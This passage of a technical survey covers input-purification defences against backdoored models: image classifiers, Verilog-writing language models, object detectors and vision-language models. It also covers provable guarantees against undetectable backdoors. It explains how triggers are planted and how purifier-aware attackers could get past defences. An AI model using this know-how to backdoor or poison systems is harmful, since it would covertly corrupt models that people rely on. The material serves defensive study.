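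But the *DiffBreak* percentages don't carry over to backdoors, so an accuracy of 17% under attack doesn't imply that a purifier-aware trigger would have an attack success rate of 83%. In those experiments any wrong label counted as a success, whereas a backdoor has to produce one particular label. The attacker also calculated a new change for each picture. A fixed trigger has to survive purification on pictures the attacker has never seen, which is probably much harder.

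An attacker with full knowledge and enough computing time at inference may not need a backdoor, since the *DiffBreak* experiments succeeded without one. Planting a purifier-aware trigger makes most sense for an attacker who will be more limited at inference, such as one who can only put a sticker on an object, but *DiffBreak* doesn't test that case.

### Voting over several purified copies

How much a majority vote helps against a backdoor depends on why the trigger sometimes survives. Suppose two purifiers both leave an attack success rate of 20% when they purify each picture once. With purifier A, every triggered picture has a one in five chance of setting off the backdoor each time it is purified. With purifier B, a fifth of the triggered pictures set it off every time and the rest never do.

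| Invented example, 11 purifications per picture | Purifier A | Purifier B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR with a single purification | 20% | 20% |
| Share of pictures that succeed at least once in 11 attempts | 91% | 20% |
| ASR with a majority vote over 11 copies | 1% | 20% |

Voting nearly eliminates the problem for purifier A but does nothing for purifier B. A test that purifies each picture only once can't distinguish the two. Voting can also make matters worse, because a trigger that survives 80% of purifications wins a vote over 11 copies about 99% of the time. An attacker who designs for the purifier aims for such a trigger, so voting is most useful against attackers who haven't prepared for it.

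Voting also multiplies the running time. At the speeds Yu and colleagues measured, purifying 11 copies would take about five seconds with SemPurify and more than two minutes with SampDetox.

*ODPure* uses a more varied form of voting. It damages the picture in many ways, such as blurring it or adding artificial snow, restores each version with a diffusion model, and keeps the detections on which the versions agree. A trigger may survive one kind of damage and not another, so the attacker has to design one that survives most kinds.

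### Secret randomness and limited knowledge

Defenders can keep the purifier's random choices secret, and in most tests they do. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine defences against adversarial examples, seven of which purified the input. The attacker knew everything except the state of the random number generator. All nine defences were less robust than their designers had reported. For one randomised purifier built on a generative model, accuracy under attack was 33.7%, not the reported 69.7%.

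Hiding the random numbers helps so little because the attacker can average over many random draws of their own and find a change that works for most of them. Kassis and colleagues suggest also keeping the purification process itself private, so that the attacker can't imitate it. They haven't tested this, and they warn that it must do more than make the attacker's calculations difficult.

Not knowing which defence is in use handicaps an attacker more. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured an AI agent's accuracy on altered pictures of web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about it and 8.3% when they did. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1% when the attacker knew about the defence, even though the test used fresh noise the attacker had not seen. The test covered only 60 pages, so the figures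 are uncertain.

An attacker who prepares for the wrong purifier may gain nothing. In *REFINE*'s autoencoder experiment, the only trigger that disappeared was the patch trained to survive shrinking. This favours a defender whose choice of purifier is hard to guess. But many purifiers use publicly available diffusion models and published settings, and an attacker who can submit pictures may be able to work out which one the defender uses.

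### What an attack costs

Attacking a diffusion purifier takes a lot of computing. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attempt to train a simpler network to imitate the purifier for use in the attack. The attempt took about 2,000 GPU-hours and fell short, probably because the imitation didn't capture how much the purifier's outputs vary. A direct attack succeeded on a weaker purifier with only nine denoising steps, after two days on two data-centre GPUs.

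The computation required also affects the tests. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) left one purifier out of its adaptive test because each evaluation needs three diffusion passes. For the others, it used a common shortcut that calculates the effect of a change as if the purifier returned its input unaltered. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this shortcut works well for blurring and JPEG compression, which leave most of the picture unchanged, but much less well for diffusion purifiers.

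A purifier that resists an attack using the shortcut may therefore still fail against a better attack. Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a majority vote, and its accuracy was 72.3% against the attack using the shortcut and 39.5% against the one using the full calculation.

Heavy computation discourages an attacker who must repeat it for every picture. It is less of an obstacle to someone planting a backdoor, who can search for a trigger once and then use it on any number of pictures.

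### Tests by the purifiers' designers

Researchers who design purifiers against adversarial examples now often attack their own purifiers. *TARO* (2026), for example, attacked the purifier and the classifier together, averaging over the purifier's randomness, and still found an improvement over earlier diffusion purifiers.

Some designers of backdoor purifiers have run comparable tests. Doan and colleagues trained models to hide the trigger from the heat maps that Februus uses. *ODPure* reports adaptive tests with two triggers, a solid colour and a real object, and the purifier lowered the success rate of the stronger attack by more than 60%. Both triggers make sense against a method that relies on damaging and restoring fine detail. But searching for a trigger with the purifier included, as Pang and colleagues did, would be a harder test than picking triggers by hand.

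In the main comparison by Yu and colleagues, the closest attack to a purifier-aware one was a patch trained to survive shrinking, but not redrawing by a diffusion model. SemPurify's low attack success rates, and those of the other purifiers in the comparison, therefore come from tests against attackers who did not know about the purifier.

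## Text, object detectors and multimodal models

Most of the purifiers described so far protect a classifier that gives each picture one label, so they can change a dog's fur or the lawn it stands on as long as the classifier still labels the picture "dog". Other models depend on more of the input. A language model may need every detail of a request, an object detector has to find everything in a scene, and a model that enlarges pictures needs nearly every pixel. A purifier can safely discard only what the task doesn't require, so a trigger hidden in the details it must keep is much harder to remove.

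### Deleting odd words

To put a trigger in text, an attacker has to add, replace or rearrange words, or change what the text is about, because they can't blend a faint overlay into a sentence as they can into an image. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied three triggers in language models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips.

| Trigger | Example |
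|---|---|
| Rare word | "cf", inserted three times |
| Sentence | "Make sure the code is correct." |
| Meaning | "provide Verilog module" becomes "provide security Verilog module" |

When the trigger is present, the model adds two lines of code that secretly copy the circuit's input. The circuit otherwise works normally, so it passes the usual tests.

ONION, a method from 2021, tries to delete the trigger. As *Probe before You Talk* (2025) explains, it assumes that a word unrelated to its context makes a text less fluent. It measures this by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text surprising. ONION removes one word at a time and computes

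score of word i = perplexity of the text − perplexity without word i

ONION then deletes the words with the highest scores. A single "cf" in a request for a counter should stand out. Three copies may be slightly harder to detect, because removing one still leaves two. The word "security" fits its sentence, so ONION is unlikely to delete it.

### Paraphrasing and back-translation

Paraphrasing is closer to image reconstruction. A second language model rewrites the whole text, and the suspect model receives only the new version. Back-translation does much the same by translating the text into another language, such as German, and back.

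*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses paraphrasing as a defence against instructions that an attacker hides in an email or other text the model reads. Paraphrasing should preserve natural instructions but not strings that mean nothing to a person, so it should also remove a backdoor trigger such as "cf".

A topic trigger should survive paraphrasing. If a backdoor fires whenever someone asks about a particular company, any faithful paraphrase of the question still has to mention the company. As with the purple car, there is no clean original to recover, because the user may have asked exactly what they wanted.

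Whether a paraphraser can remove a style trigger without losing needed content depends on the model's task. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses an emotional writing style as the trigger. On a news-classification task, poisoning 5% of the training data gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on all seven models. The topic of a news story doesn't depend on its tone, so a paraphraser told to write neutrally could remove this trigger and keep the content. If the task were to judge the writer's mood, neutral paraphrasing would also remove the information the model needs.

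The paraphraser is also a language model, so it may refuse a request for bomb-building instructions instead of rewording it. Paraphrasing also delays every answer, because the main model can't start until the paraphrase is ready.

### Separating a request from its wording

Yang and colleagues could define the content of a chip design request quite precisely, as its functional requirements. A requirement is functional if changing it would change how the circuit should behave in tests. In "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean", the functional part is "8-bit synchronous counter". They trained a small language model on 9,600 examples to extract this part.

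Passing on only the functional part would remove all three triggers, but also harmless remarks that help the model write good code. The method therefore runs the suspect model on both the full request and the extracted one. When the two versions produce very different predictions for the next piece of code, the method gives more weight to the extracted version. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many online services don't provide.

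Across three code-writing models, the average ASR fell from 89% to 2.2% on one set of tasks and 1.4% on another. ONION, paraphrasing and back-translation left the average ASR at least ten percentage points higher. Yang and colleagues also warn that paraphrasing can corrupt functional requirements, a serious problem when one wrong word changes the circuit.

The method depends on attackers keeping triggers out of the functional part. Yang and colleagues argue that a functional trigger would risk failing the tests, would be hard to make both rare enough and common enough, and might never appear in a customer's request. The point about tests is weak for this attack, because a backdoor that fires when a customer asks for a 32-bit counter could add the same two lines and still pass. The other two points are more convincing, but they show only that such a trigger would be inconvenient.

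### ODPure: agreement among 45 versions

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence score. In *ODPure*'s tests, the trigger made the detector label other objects as people, miss objects of one class, or report an object where there was none. A purifier has to prevent these errors without disturbing the rest of the scene.

ODPure looks for agreement among damaged and restored versions of the picture. It damages the picture in 15 ways, at three strengths each, then repairs each of the 45 versions with a restoration network followed by Stable Diffusion. It assumes that every kind of damage affects real objects to a similar degree but affects a trigger very unevenly.

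The detector then processes all 45 versions, and ODPure pools the boxes. For two boxes with the same label, it calculates

D = (1 − IoU) + d

where IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and d is the distance between their centres on a scale from 0 to 1. A clustering algorithm groups boxes that lie within 0.5 of one another and discards those without enough neighbours. A group needs roughly ten boxes, and ODPure keeps the most confident one.

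Ten out of 45 is far short of a majority. The low threshold helps recover an object that the trigger has hidden, because the object has to reappear in only some of the versions. But a false object can also survive if the trigger still works in about ten of them.

The table shows results on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the detector finds and labels objects, averaged over all classes, and the figures here are for the chessboard trigger. The white square is the solid-colour trigger from ODPure's purifier-aware tests.

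| Attack and detector | mAP: before → after | ASR, chessboard: before → after | ASR, white square: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, YOLO | 0.4% → 52.0% | 94.6% → 1.5% | 95.0% → 62.3% |
| Wrong label, Faster R-CNN | 6.3% → 47.0% | 91.9% → 16.3% | 91.1% → 70.9% |
| Missing object, YOLO | 52.4% → 54.1% | 99.9% → 25.4% | 96.1% → 56.4% |
| Missing object, Faster R-CNN | 50.3% → 51.4% | 81.7% → 28.0% | 86.6% → 38.5% |
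| False object, YOLO | 52.8% → 54.4% | 99.8% → 0.0% | 88.2% → 57.0% |
| False object, Faster R-CNN | 49.1% → 49.5% | 95.4% → 0.0% | 92.6% → 51.2% |

The perfect scores against false objects are partly due to an easier test, because the chessboard trigger was 15 pixels wide for that attack and 29 for the other two. The white square trigger was 15 pixels wide for all three attacks, and with it, false objects were no easier to prevent than missing ones.

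The main text of *ODPure* reports that the white square's ASR fell by over 60%, but in the detailed results on two sets of pictures, it fell by only 22% to 56%.

ODPure preserves the scene well. Against the wrong-label attack on YOLO, ZIP achieved a similar ASR of 2.8%, but its mAP was only 30.6%, probably because its blur removes edges that the detector needs.

Purifying one picture takes about 15 seconds on a single graphics card, and the reconstructions take nearly all of that time. A faster version used only the most effective type of damage, a moderate blur. Against attacks that make objects go missing on COCO, its ASR was 30.0%, not much worse than the full method's 25.4%. On another set of pictures, its ASR was 37.4%, compared with 20.8% for the full method. One reconstruction should take about a third of a second, but a defender who has never seen the trigger can't know which type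 of damage to choose.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question or instruction, and writes an answer. Purifiers that change the pixels have done badly on these models. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted six backdoors in LLaVA, an openly available model, so that a picture with the trigger made it write "You have been hacked lol."

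On questions about photographs, SampDetox left the attack success rate at 94% or higher for every attack. ZIP left it between 74% and 95% for five of the attacks and reduced it sharply only for the warp trigger, to 7%.

Zhang and colleagues trace the backdoor to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences the next word. The model divides the picture into small pieces called visual tokens, and those containing the trigger draw attention away from the question. When the researchers forced the model to attend equally to every visual token, the backdoor stopped working, even though the trigger's pixels were intact. This is good evidence that the trigger works through attention, but it doesn't explain why the trigger still attracts so much attention after purification.

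Their tests also show that preprocessing can set off a backdoor by itself. One model often gave the attacker's sentence for clean pictures that had undergone a simple spatial transformation. It captioned the same pictures normally without the defence, so the transformation presumably introduced something that resembled the trigger.

### PurMM

*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) removes suspicious visual tokens without using a generator to repaint pixels. The method resembles Februus, but it uses attention instead of a heat map to find what to remove. The defender needs access to the model's internals.

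PurMM first runs the model normally and records how much attention each visual token receives in every layer. Within each layer, it clusters the tokens and marks the cluster with the highest average attention. In early layers this marks many harmless tokens, because triggers attract attention mainly in the later half of the network. PurMM therefore keeps a mark from an early layer only if the same token or an adjacent one is also marked in a later layer. Finally, it sets the marked tokens to zero and has the model answer again.

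Jiang and colleagues tested a small black square in the centre of the picture as the trigger. The clean score is accuracy for question answering and agreement with human-written captions for captioning.

| Model and task | ASR, no defence | ASR, ZIP | ASR, PurMM | Clean score: no defence → PurMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, science questions | 99.6% | 74.9% | 0.8% | 87.3 → 84.6 |
| LLaVA, diagram questions | 84.4% | 67.6% | 4.0% | 82.3 → 80.1 |
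| LLaVA, captions | 83.0% | 20.3% | 5.4% | 71.2 → 66.2 |
| InternVL, science questions | 97.5% | 72.4% | 8.5% | 97.9 → 90.3 |
| InternVL, diagram questions | 93.1% | 76.6% | 31.5% | 97.2 → 93.9 |
| InternVL, captions | 85.5% | 33.7% | 27.3% | 47.8 → 46.2 |

On LLaVA's science questions, PurMM also restored accuracy on triggered pictures to 83.9%, almost the same as on clean ones, compared with 23.2% after ZIP. The results on InternVL are clearly weaker. PurMM doesn't check whether a picture is suspicious, so it removes the most attended tokens from clean pictures too, and the question may be about those tokens.

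An attacker can try to spread the attention more thinly by using several black squares, but this raised the ASR on LLaVA only to 2.9% with two squares and 3.6% with three. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a larger weakness when they tested PurMM on LLaVA captions in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. PurMM completely stopped an ordinary patch backdoor but left an ASR of 50.0% for TrojVLM, an attack that inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise accurate caption. They suggest that inserting a phrase disturbs attention less than replacing the whole caption.

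Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival defence that repairs the model's weights, but they used PurMM's official code and default settings. They found that an answer took 4.7 seconds with PurMM and 1.5 seconds without it.

### SemPurify on CLIP and on enlarged pictures

Yu and colleagues tested SemPurify, their tag-guided purifier, on two other kinds of model. One was CLIP, which matches pictures with written descriptions and which users can adapt to classify pictures from a few examples. The attack on it, BadCLIP, uses a nearly invisible trigger.

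SemPurify lowered the ASR from 98.3% to 0.20% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, and from 99.3% to 3.20% on OxfordPets, a set of cats and dogs. PA was 91.3% on Caltech101 and 93.3% on OxfordPets.

The Caltech101 result is weak evidence for SemPurify in particular, because shrinking and padding the pictures alone lowered the ASR to 0.9%. OxfordPets is a better test, since shrinking left the ASR at 47.9% there. ZIP, DataElixir and SampDetox did nearly as well as SemPurify, with ASRs between 4% and 6.3%. The faintness of the trigger may help explain why pixel purifiers succeed here but fail on LLaVA, though the models and training also differ.

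The other test used a super-resolution model, which turns a small picture into a larger, sharper one. When the input contains the trigger, the model produces a picture the attacker chose. Yu and colleagues compared outputs by structural similarity.

| Purifier | Clean input: similarity to the correct picture | Triggered input: similarity to the attacker's picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.86 |
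| BDMAE | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| ZIP | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| DataElixir | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| SampDetox | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| SemPurify | 0.78 | 0.20 |

SemPurify has the best figures in both columns, but the loss on clean pictures is substantial. Any detail the purifier invents counts as an error here, even if it looks natural. The table also has no equivalent of PA, so it doesn't show whether SemPurify recovered the correct enlargement of triggered pictures.

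### What counts as the same content

A purifier might turn a photograph of a street with five pedestrians and a shop sign into a convincing image with four pedestrians and an illegible sign. Whether this is acceptable depends on the model that uses the image.

| Task | What has to survive | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the scene | Enough to recognise a street | The number of people, the sign, most details |
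| Detect objects | Every object's class, place and size | Fine texture, the wording of the sign |
| Answer a question | Whatever the question concerns | Everything else |
| Enlarge the picture | Nearly every pixel | Almost nothing |

Question answering is difficult for the purifiers tested here because they redraw the picture without using the question. They have to preserve anything a user might ask about, including small print that blurring destroys. A purifier that used the question could discard much more, but it would still have to keep a trigger that was part of the answer, such as a car's colour when the user asks for it.

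## What can be proved about cleaning inputs

A proof can show that a purifier stops every trigger of a certain kind, including those an attacker designs to get past it, whereas tests cover only the triggers somebody tried. But a proof needs an assumption, for example about the trigger's size, the directions in which it changes the input, or the model's task. None of the main results gives a useful guarantee for an ordinary image classifier, mostly because photographs don't satisfy the assumptions.

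### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a defender can't always find a backdoor by examining the model. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits.

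Their first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone can check it with a public key, but nobody can produce one without the secret key. The company treats each application as a message followed by a signature, and builds the signature check into the classifier beside the ordinary calculation. Honest applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally on them. To use the backdoor, the company signs the main part of an application and writes the signature into the least significant digits. The check then succeeds and overrides the ordinary answer.

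If secure digital signatures exist, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing some inputs with the trigger doesn't help anyone make new ones. But an inspector who reads the network's weights may notice the signature check.

Another construction hides the backdoor from such an inspector too. It applies to a simple kind of model, known as random Fourier features, which computes

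h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Honest training draws the vectors gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the answer. Distinguishing these vectors from honestly drawn ones is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are too hard even for quantum computers.

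In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues described a working version in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. They used only standard Python libraries and inputs of 64 numbers. Adding the secret vector reversed 86.9% of predictions at first, and 99.8% after they changed one parameter. Using six statistical tests, they found no difference between the backdoored model and one without the backdoor. They caution that the hardness results apply as the inputs grow, so these results don't show that a model this small is secure against a determined inspector.

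In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to two standard types of image classifier, ResNet and the vision transformer. They strengthened a direction in a trained network that already separated two classes, then searched for a change to the picture that pushes it along that direction. They conjecture, but do not prove, that nobody can tell such a network from a clean one. Five defences, including Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse, failed to stop the backdoor without making the model unusable, but none of them cleans the pictures that the model receives.

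A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be easy to remove. Rounding every figure on the loan application would destroy the signature in their last digits, even if the bank suspected nothing. The proofs of undetectability concern what an inspector can learn about the model and don't imply that the trigger survives a change to the input. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker could protect the signature with an error-correcting code, which lets a reader recover a message after some damage. The signature would then stay valid under changes much smaller than the trigger itself.

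### Averaging over noisy copies

The defence that Goldwasser and colleagues propose is to add random noise to the input many times, run the suspect model on each noisy copy, and average the answers. For a model h with outputs between −1 and 1, the smoothed model is

h̃(x) = average of h(x + noise)

where the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Their theorem has two parts. For any two inputs x and x′,

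|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) · ‖x − x′‖

and

error of h̃ ≤ error of h + 2Lσ√d

Here the error is the average distance from the true answer, d is the number of values in an input, and L limits how fast the true answer can change as the input moves.

The inequality for x and x′ holds for any h, even a malicious one. Moving from x to x′ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the two clouds mostly overlap, so the two averages use nearly the same outputs of h. A defender who knows an upper bound on the length of the trigger can therefore choose a σ well above that bound.

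The accuracy guarantee also requires that the true answer change gradually with the input and that ordinary inputs be spread evenly over some region. Photographs don't meet the second condition, because evenly spread pixel values nearly always look like static. A defender can safely measure accuracy after smoothing instead, because the protection against small triggers doesn't depend on these assumptions.

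For pictures, the noise has to be very large. The constant e√2, about 3.8, is larger than necessary, and calculating the overlap of the two clouds directly gives about 0.8. Even with the smaller constant, limiting the effect of the three-by-three white patch from the earlier noise example to 0.5 requires a σ of about 8, when the whole brightness range is only 2. The faint overlay in that example requires a σ of about 1.8, and few classifiers could recognise anything in pictures with either amount of noise.

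To help with this, the defender can use a diffusion model to denoise the noisy copy before classifying it. The inequality holds for any h, so h can be the diffusion model and classifier together. The guarantee therefore covers a simple noise-and-denoise purifier if the denoiser receives only the noisy copy and the defender averages over many runs. With ᾱ_t at 0.5, which corresponds to a σ of 1, the overlay can move the average by at most about 0.9. That isn't enough to change the label if the average for the clean picture is close to 1. For the patch, the bound is above 2, which is useless because no two outputs differ by more than 2. The guarantee doesn't cover ZIP, because ZIP keeps using the received picture as the noise fades.

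The number of copies needed doesn't depend on the size of the picture, but it can still be large. By a standard bound, about 1,060 copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence. A purifier that takes half a second per copy would take almost nine minutes to process them.

The defence also fails if the defender underestimates the trigger's length. An attacker who knows σ can plant a backdoor with a longer trigger, and the defender can only respond by adding more noise. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that other methods might catch such large changes. They also warn that an attacker may be able to hide a backdoor that the defender could stop only with enough noise to ruin the predictions on clean inputs.

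Collins and colleagues didn't test smoothing on their undetectable backdoor, but another of their results suggests that it might work badly. Adding a random fake key, presumably about as long as the real one, reversed 49% of predictions. Noise strong enough to mask the real key might therefore reduce the model to guessing on clean inputs too.

### Querying inputs unrelated to the received one

Smoothing guarantees that x and x′ get similar answers, but both may be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that an attacker can corrupt the model throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that flags suspicious returns, and the seller keeps a secret list of people whose returns always pass. If the seller has corrupted the model around such a person's return, noisy copies of that return also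 pass. The neighbourhood is such a small part of all possible inputs that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

Goldwasser and colleagues instead query the model at random inputs spread over the whole range. Each query on its own looks like an ordinary input, so a model that is nearly always right is probably right on it. The queries are correlated so that the defender can combine the model's answers into the answer for the original input x. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The technique, called random self-reduction, goes back to work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs.

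The simplest case is a linear function modulo a prime p, f(x) = ax, where the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. For any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The defender draws r uniformly at random and uses the suspect model to compute both terms on the right. For any fixed x, the number x + r is also uniformly random. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, it has a 1% chance of being wrong at each of r and x + r, so the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 2%. This bound holds for every x, triggered or not, because the attacker's choice of x does not affect the distribution of either query.

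Take p = 101 and f(x) = 7x mod p, and suppose the attacker has made the model answer 0 instead of 35 when x = 5. With r = 60, the model gives 51 for the input 65 and 16 for the input 60, and 51 − 16 = 35 is the right answer. The method fails only if one of the queries is 5, which happens when r is 0 or 5, two of the 101 possible values (about 2%).

Taking the majority of three attempts lowers the chance of failure to about 0.12%. This works because each attempt uses a fresh r and no input fails more than 2% of the time. Some triggers may survive a purifier every time, and voting would not help against those.

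If x already contains a trigger, this method gives the true answer for the triggered x and never recovers the clean input. That answer would be enough for image classification, where a trigger normally leaves the true label unchanged.

### Which functions allow this

With real numbers, x + r can fall outside the range of inputs the model was trained for. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two random points that lie on a straight line with x, then extend a straight line through the model's answers at those points to get a value at x. Each point must by itself be uniformly distributed over the whole region, so drawing them takes care. In a ball with 100 dimensions, only one in 2¹⁰⁰ uniformly drawn points lies within half the radius of the centre. If x is at the centre, picking a point evenly along the line would put far too many queries near x, where the attacker may have corrupted the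 model.

The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of dimensions n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n examples. But small errors in the two answers grow when the defender extends the line. To guarantee an answer within δ of the truth, the model must be within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs. For a small colour picture with 3,072 values, that is about δ/61,000.

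A similar method works for polynomials of degree k. The defender queries k + 1 points on a line and fits a polynomial through the answers. The errors can grow by a factor of roughly (nk²)ᵏ, so the method is practical only for low degrees or extremely accurate models.

The third class contains functions of inputs that are each 1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs. For example, the rule "answer x₁ if x₃ is 1, and x₂ otherwise" equals

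½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₃ − ½x₂x₃

The method requires every nonzero weight to have a size of at least some τ. The defender queries the suspect model to find which products have large weights, then discards the model's values for those weights and estimates them again from trusted labelled examples. If the model is accurate enough (wrong on at most about 0.17% of inputs for the τ = ½ used here), its list of products is the same as for the true function, so the attacker has practically no influence on the result. Small decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs meet the requirement on weights.

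In all these cases, the defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of trusted examples. The defender has to assume that the true answers follow a linear function, or one of the other kinds. The main attraction of the approach is that this assumption is about the world, so it doesn't require trusting the seller.

The method works only if the function has some structure. Goldwasser and colleagues consider functions that assign 0 or 1 to every input at random. Knowing the values at other inputs then doesn't help determine the value at x, and querying the suspect model is no better than collecting labelled examples and learning from scratch.

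In image classification, no known rule gives the label of one photograph from the labels of randomly chosen others. Adding two photographs doesn't produce a picture whose label is the sum of theirs. Mirroring a picture of a cat preserves its label, but the mirrored picture still contains nearly everything in the original, including the trigger in mirrored form, and an attacker can corrupt the model on mirrored pictures too. In the linear case, x + r by itself reveals nothing about x, whereas a purified picture must still show the cat for the suspect model to recognise it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect practical models.

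### Projecting onto the directions that clean data uses

A guarantee closer to ordinary purification comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model called a policy chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who downloads a policy and lacks the resources to retrain it. The attacker can alter what the policy observes, such as by putting a sticker in view of a self-driving car's camera.

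The defender first runs the policy in a trusted place, such as a closed test track, and records the observations. A standard calculation gives the directions in which the observations vary, ranked by variance. The defender keeps the top d directions, which span the "safe subspace". After that, the policy receives only the projection of each observation onto that subspace.

Suppose clean observations are points on a plane that always lie on the horizontal axis, such as (3, 0). If a trigger adds (0, 2), the policy would observe (3, 2), but projecting onto the axis gives (3, 0) again. The defender doesn't have to know what the trigger is, or even whether there is one. If the trigger adds (1, 2) instead, the projection gives (4, 0), and the horizontal part of the trigger survives. The projection is an extreme version of the denoiser in the earlier Gaussian example, since it keeps some directions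 completely and removes the rest.

The guarantee rests mainly on the assumption that the whole trigger lies outside the safe subspace. The policy must also respond gradually, with its action probabilities changing by at most L per unit of change in the observation, and the triggered observations must have a bounded average size. With enough clean observations, the reward lost compared with the best policy in a clean environment is then, with high probability, at most

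L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

where D is the number of values in an observation, λᵢ is the variance of clean observations along direction i, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The square root measures the clean content that the projection discards, and this part of the loss remains however much data the defender collects. The term ε comes from estimating the subspace, and shrinks as the number of clean observations grows. Estimation is harder if λ_d and λ_{d+1} are nearly equal, because it is then unclear where the safe subspace ends.

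The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 100, while 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If L is 1, the discarded part of a clean observation must typically be shorter than 0.01 for the guarantee to be informative.

Bharti and colleagues also report that the method performed well on two Atari games. In one, the trigger changed a byte of memory that is always zero in normal play, so it satisfied the main assumption by construction. In the other, the trigger was a small square in a corner of the screen. Photographs are harder because any part of them can vary, so a white square in the corner is likely to overlap with directions in which natural pictures vary.

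Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails. Their paper, *ORAN-DEFEND*, applies the method to policies that control mobile phone networks. Each observation records eight measurements, such as download speed and signal strength, at 20 moments, giving 160 numbers. They kept 20 directions and tested four ways of planting a backdoor. When they confined the trigger to the other 140 directions, the projection restored all the performance lost to the attack.

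They then let the trigger change the measurements freely. The next table shows how much of the trigger's length lay outside the safe subspace and how much of the lost performance each defence restored. The autoencoder is a nonlinear purifier with no guarantee, and they trained it only on clean observations.

| Attack | Trigger outside the subspace | Restored by projection | Restored by autoencoder |
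|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The algebra guarantees that any part of the trigger inside the subspace passes through the projection unchanged. Uddin and colleagues also conclude that the share of the trigger outside the subspace is the only thing that predicts recovery, but four attacks are too few to establish that. Recovery also depends on clean data. When a tenth of the data used to find the subspace contained triggers, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the subspace then included the trigger's direction.

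The autoencoder removed triggers that the projection had to keep, which is encouraging for reconstruction. A small classifier could also tell the triggered observations from clean ones perfectly. So these triggers used the same directions as clean data but combined them differently. The results may not carry over to triggers that lack this difference.

### When a triggered input is also a natural input

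A purifier can't distinguish a triggered picture from a natural one with the same pixels. If their true labels, y and y′, differ, the model must misclassify at least one of the pictures. Neither more computing power nor replacing f with a perfect model would help, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

The limit also applies when the overlap is only partial. Let V be the total variation distance between triggered pictures with true label y and natural pictures with label y′. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any set of pictures, so it is 0 if the groups are identically distributed and 1 if they don't overlap. Since no processing can increase this distance,

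PA on the triggered pictures + CA on the natural pictures ≤ 1 + V

If V is 0.2 and the defender requires 95% clean accuracy, at most 25% of the triggered pictures can get their true label, whichever purifier the defender uses.

The two labels needn't conflict, however. Suppose the backdoor labels purple cars as birds, as in the earlier example, and an attacker recolours pictures of cars so well that they are indistinguishable from photographs of purple cars. The right label is "car" in both cases, and a purifier that paints every car grey would restore that label. But it must also discard the colour of genuine purple cars, which some tasks need.

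Nobody can calculate V for most triggers, because there is no exact description of natural pictures. V is probably close to 1 for a white square in the corner of a photograph, since few natural pictures contain such a square. In that case the limit allows an almost perfect purifier, but no one has proved that any existing purifier comes close to that.
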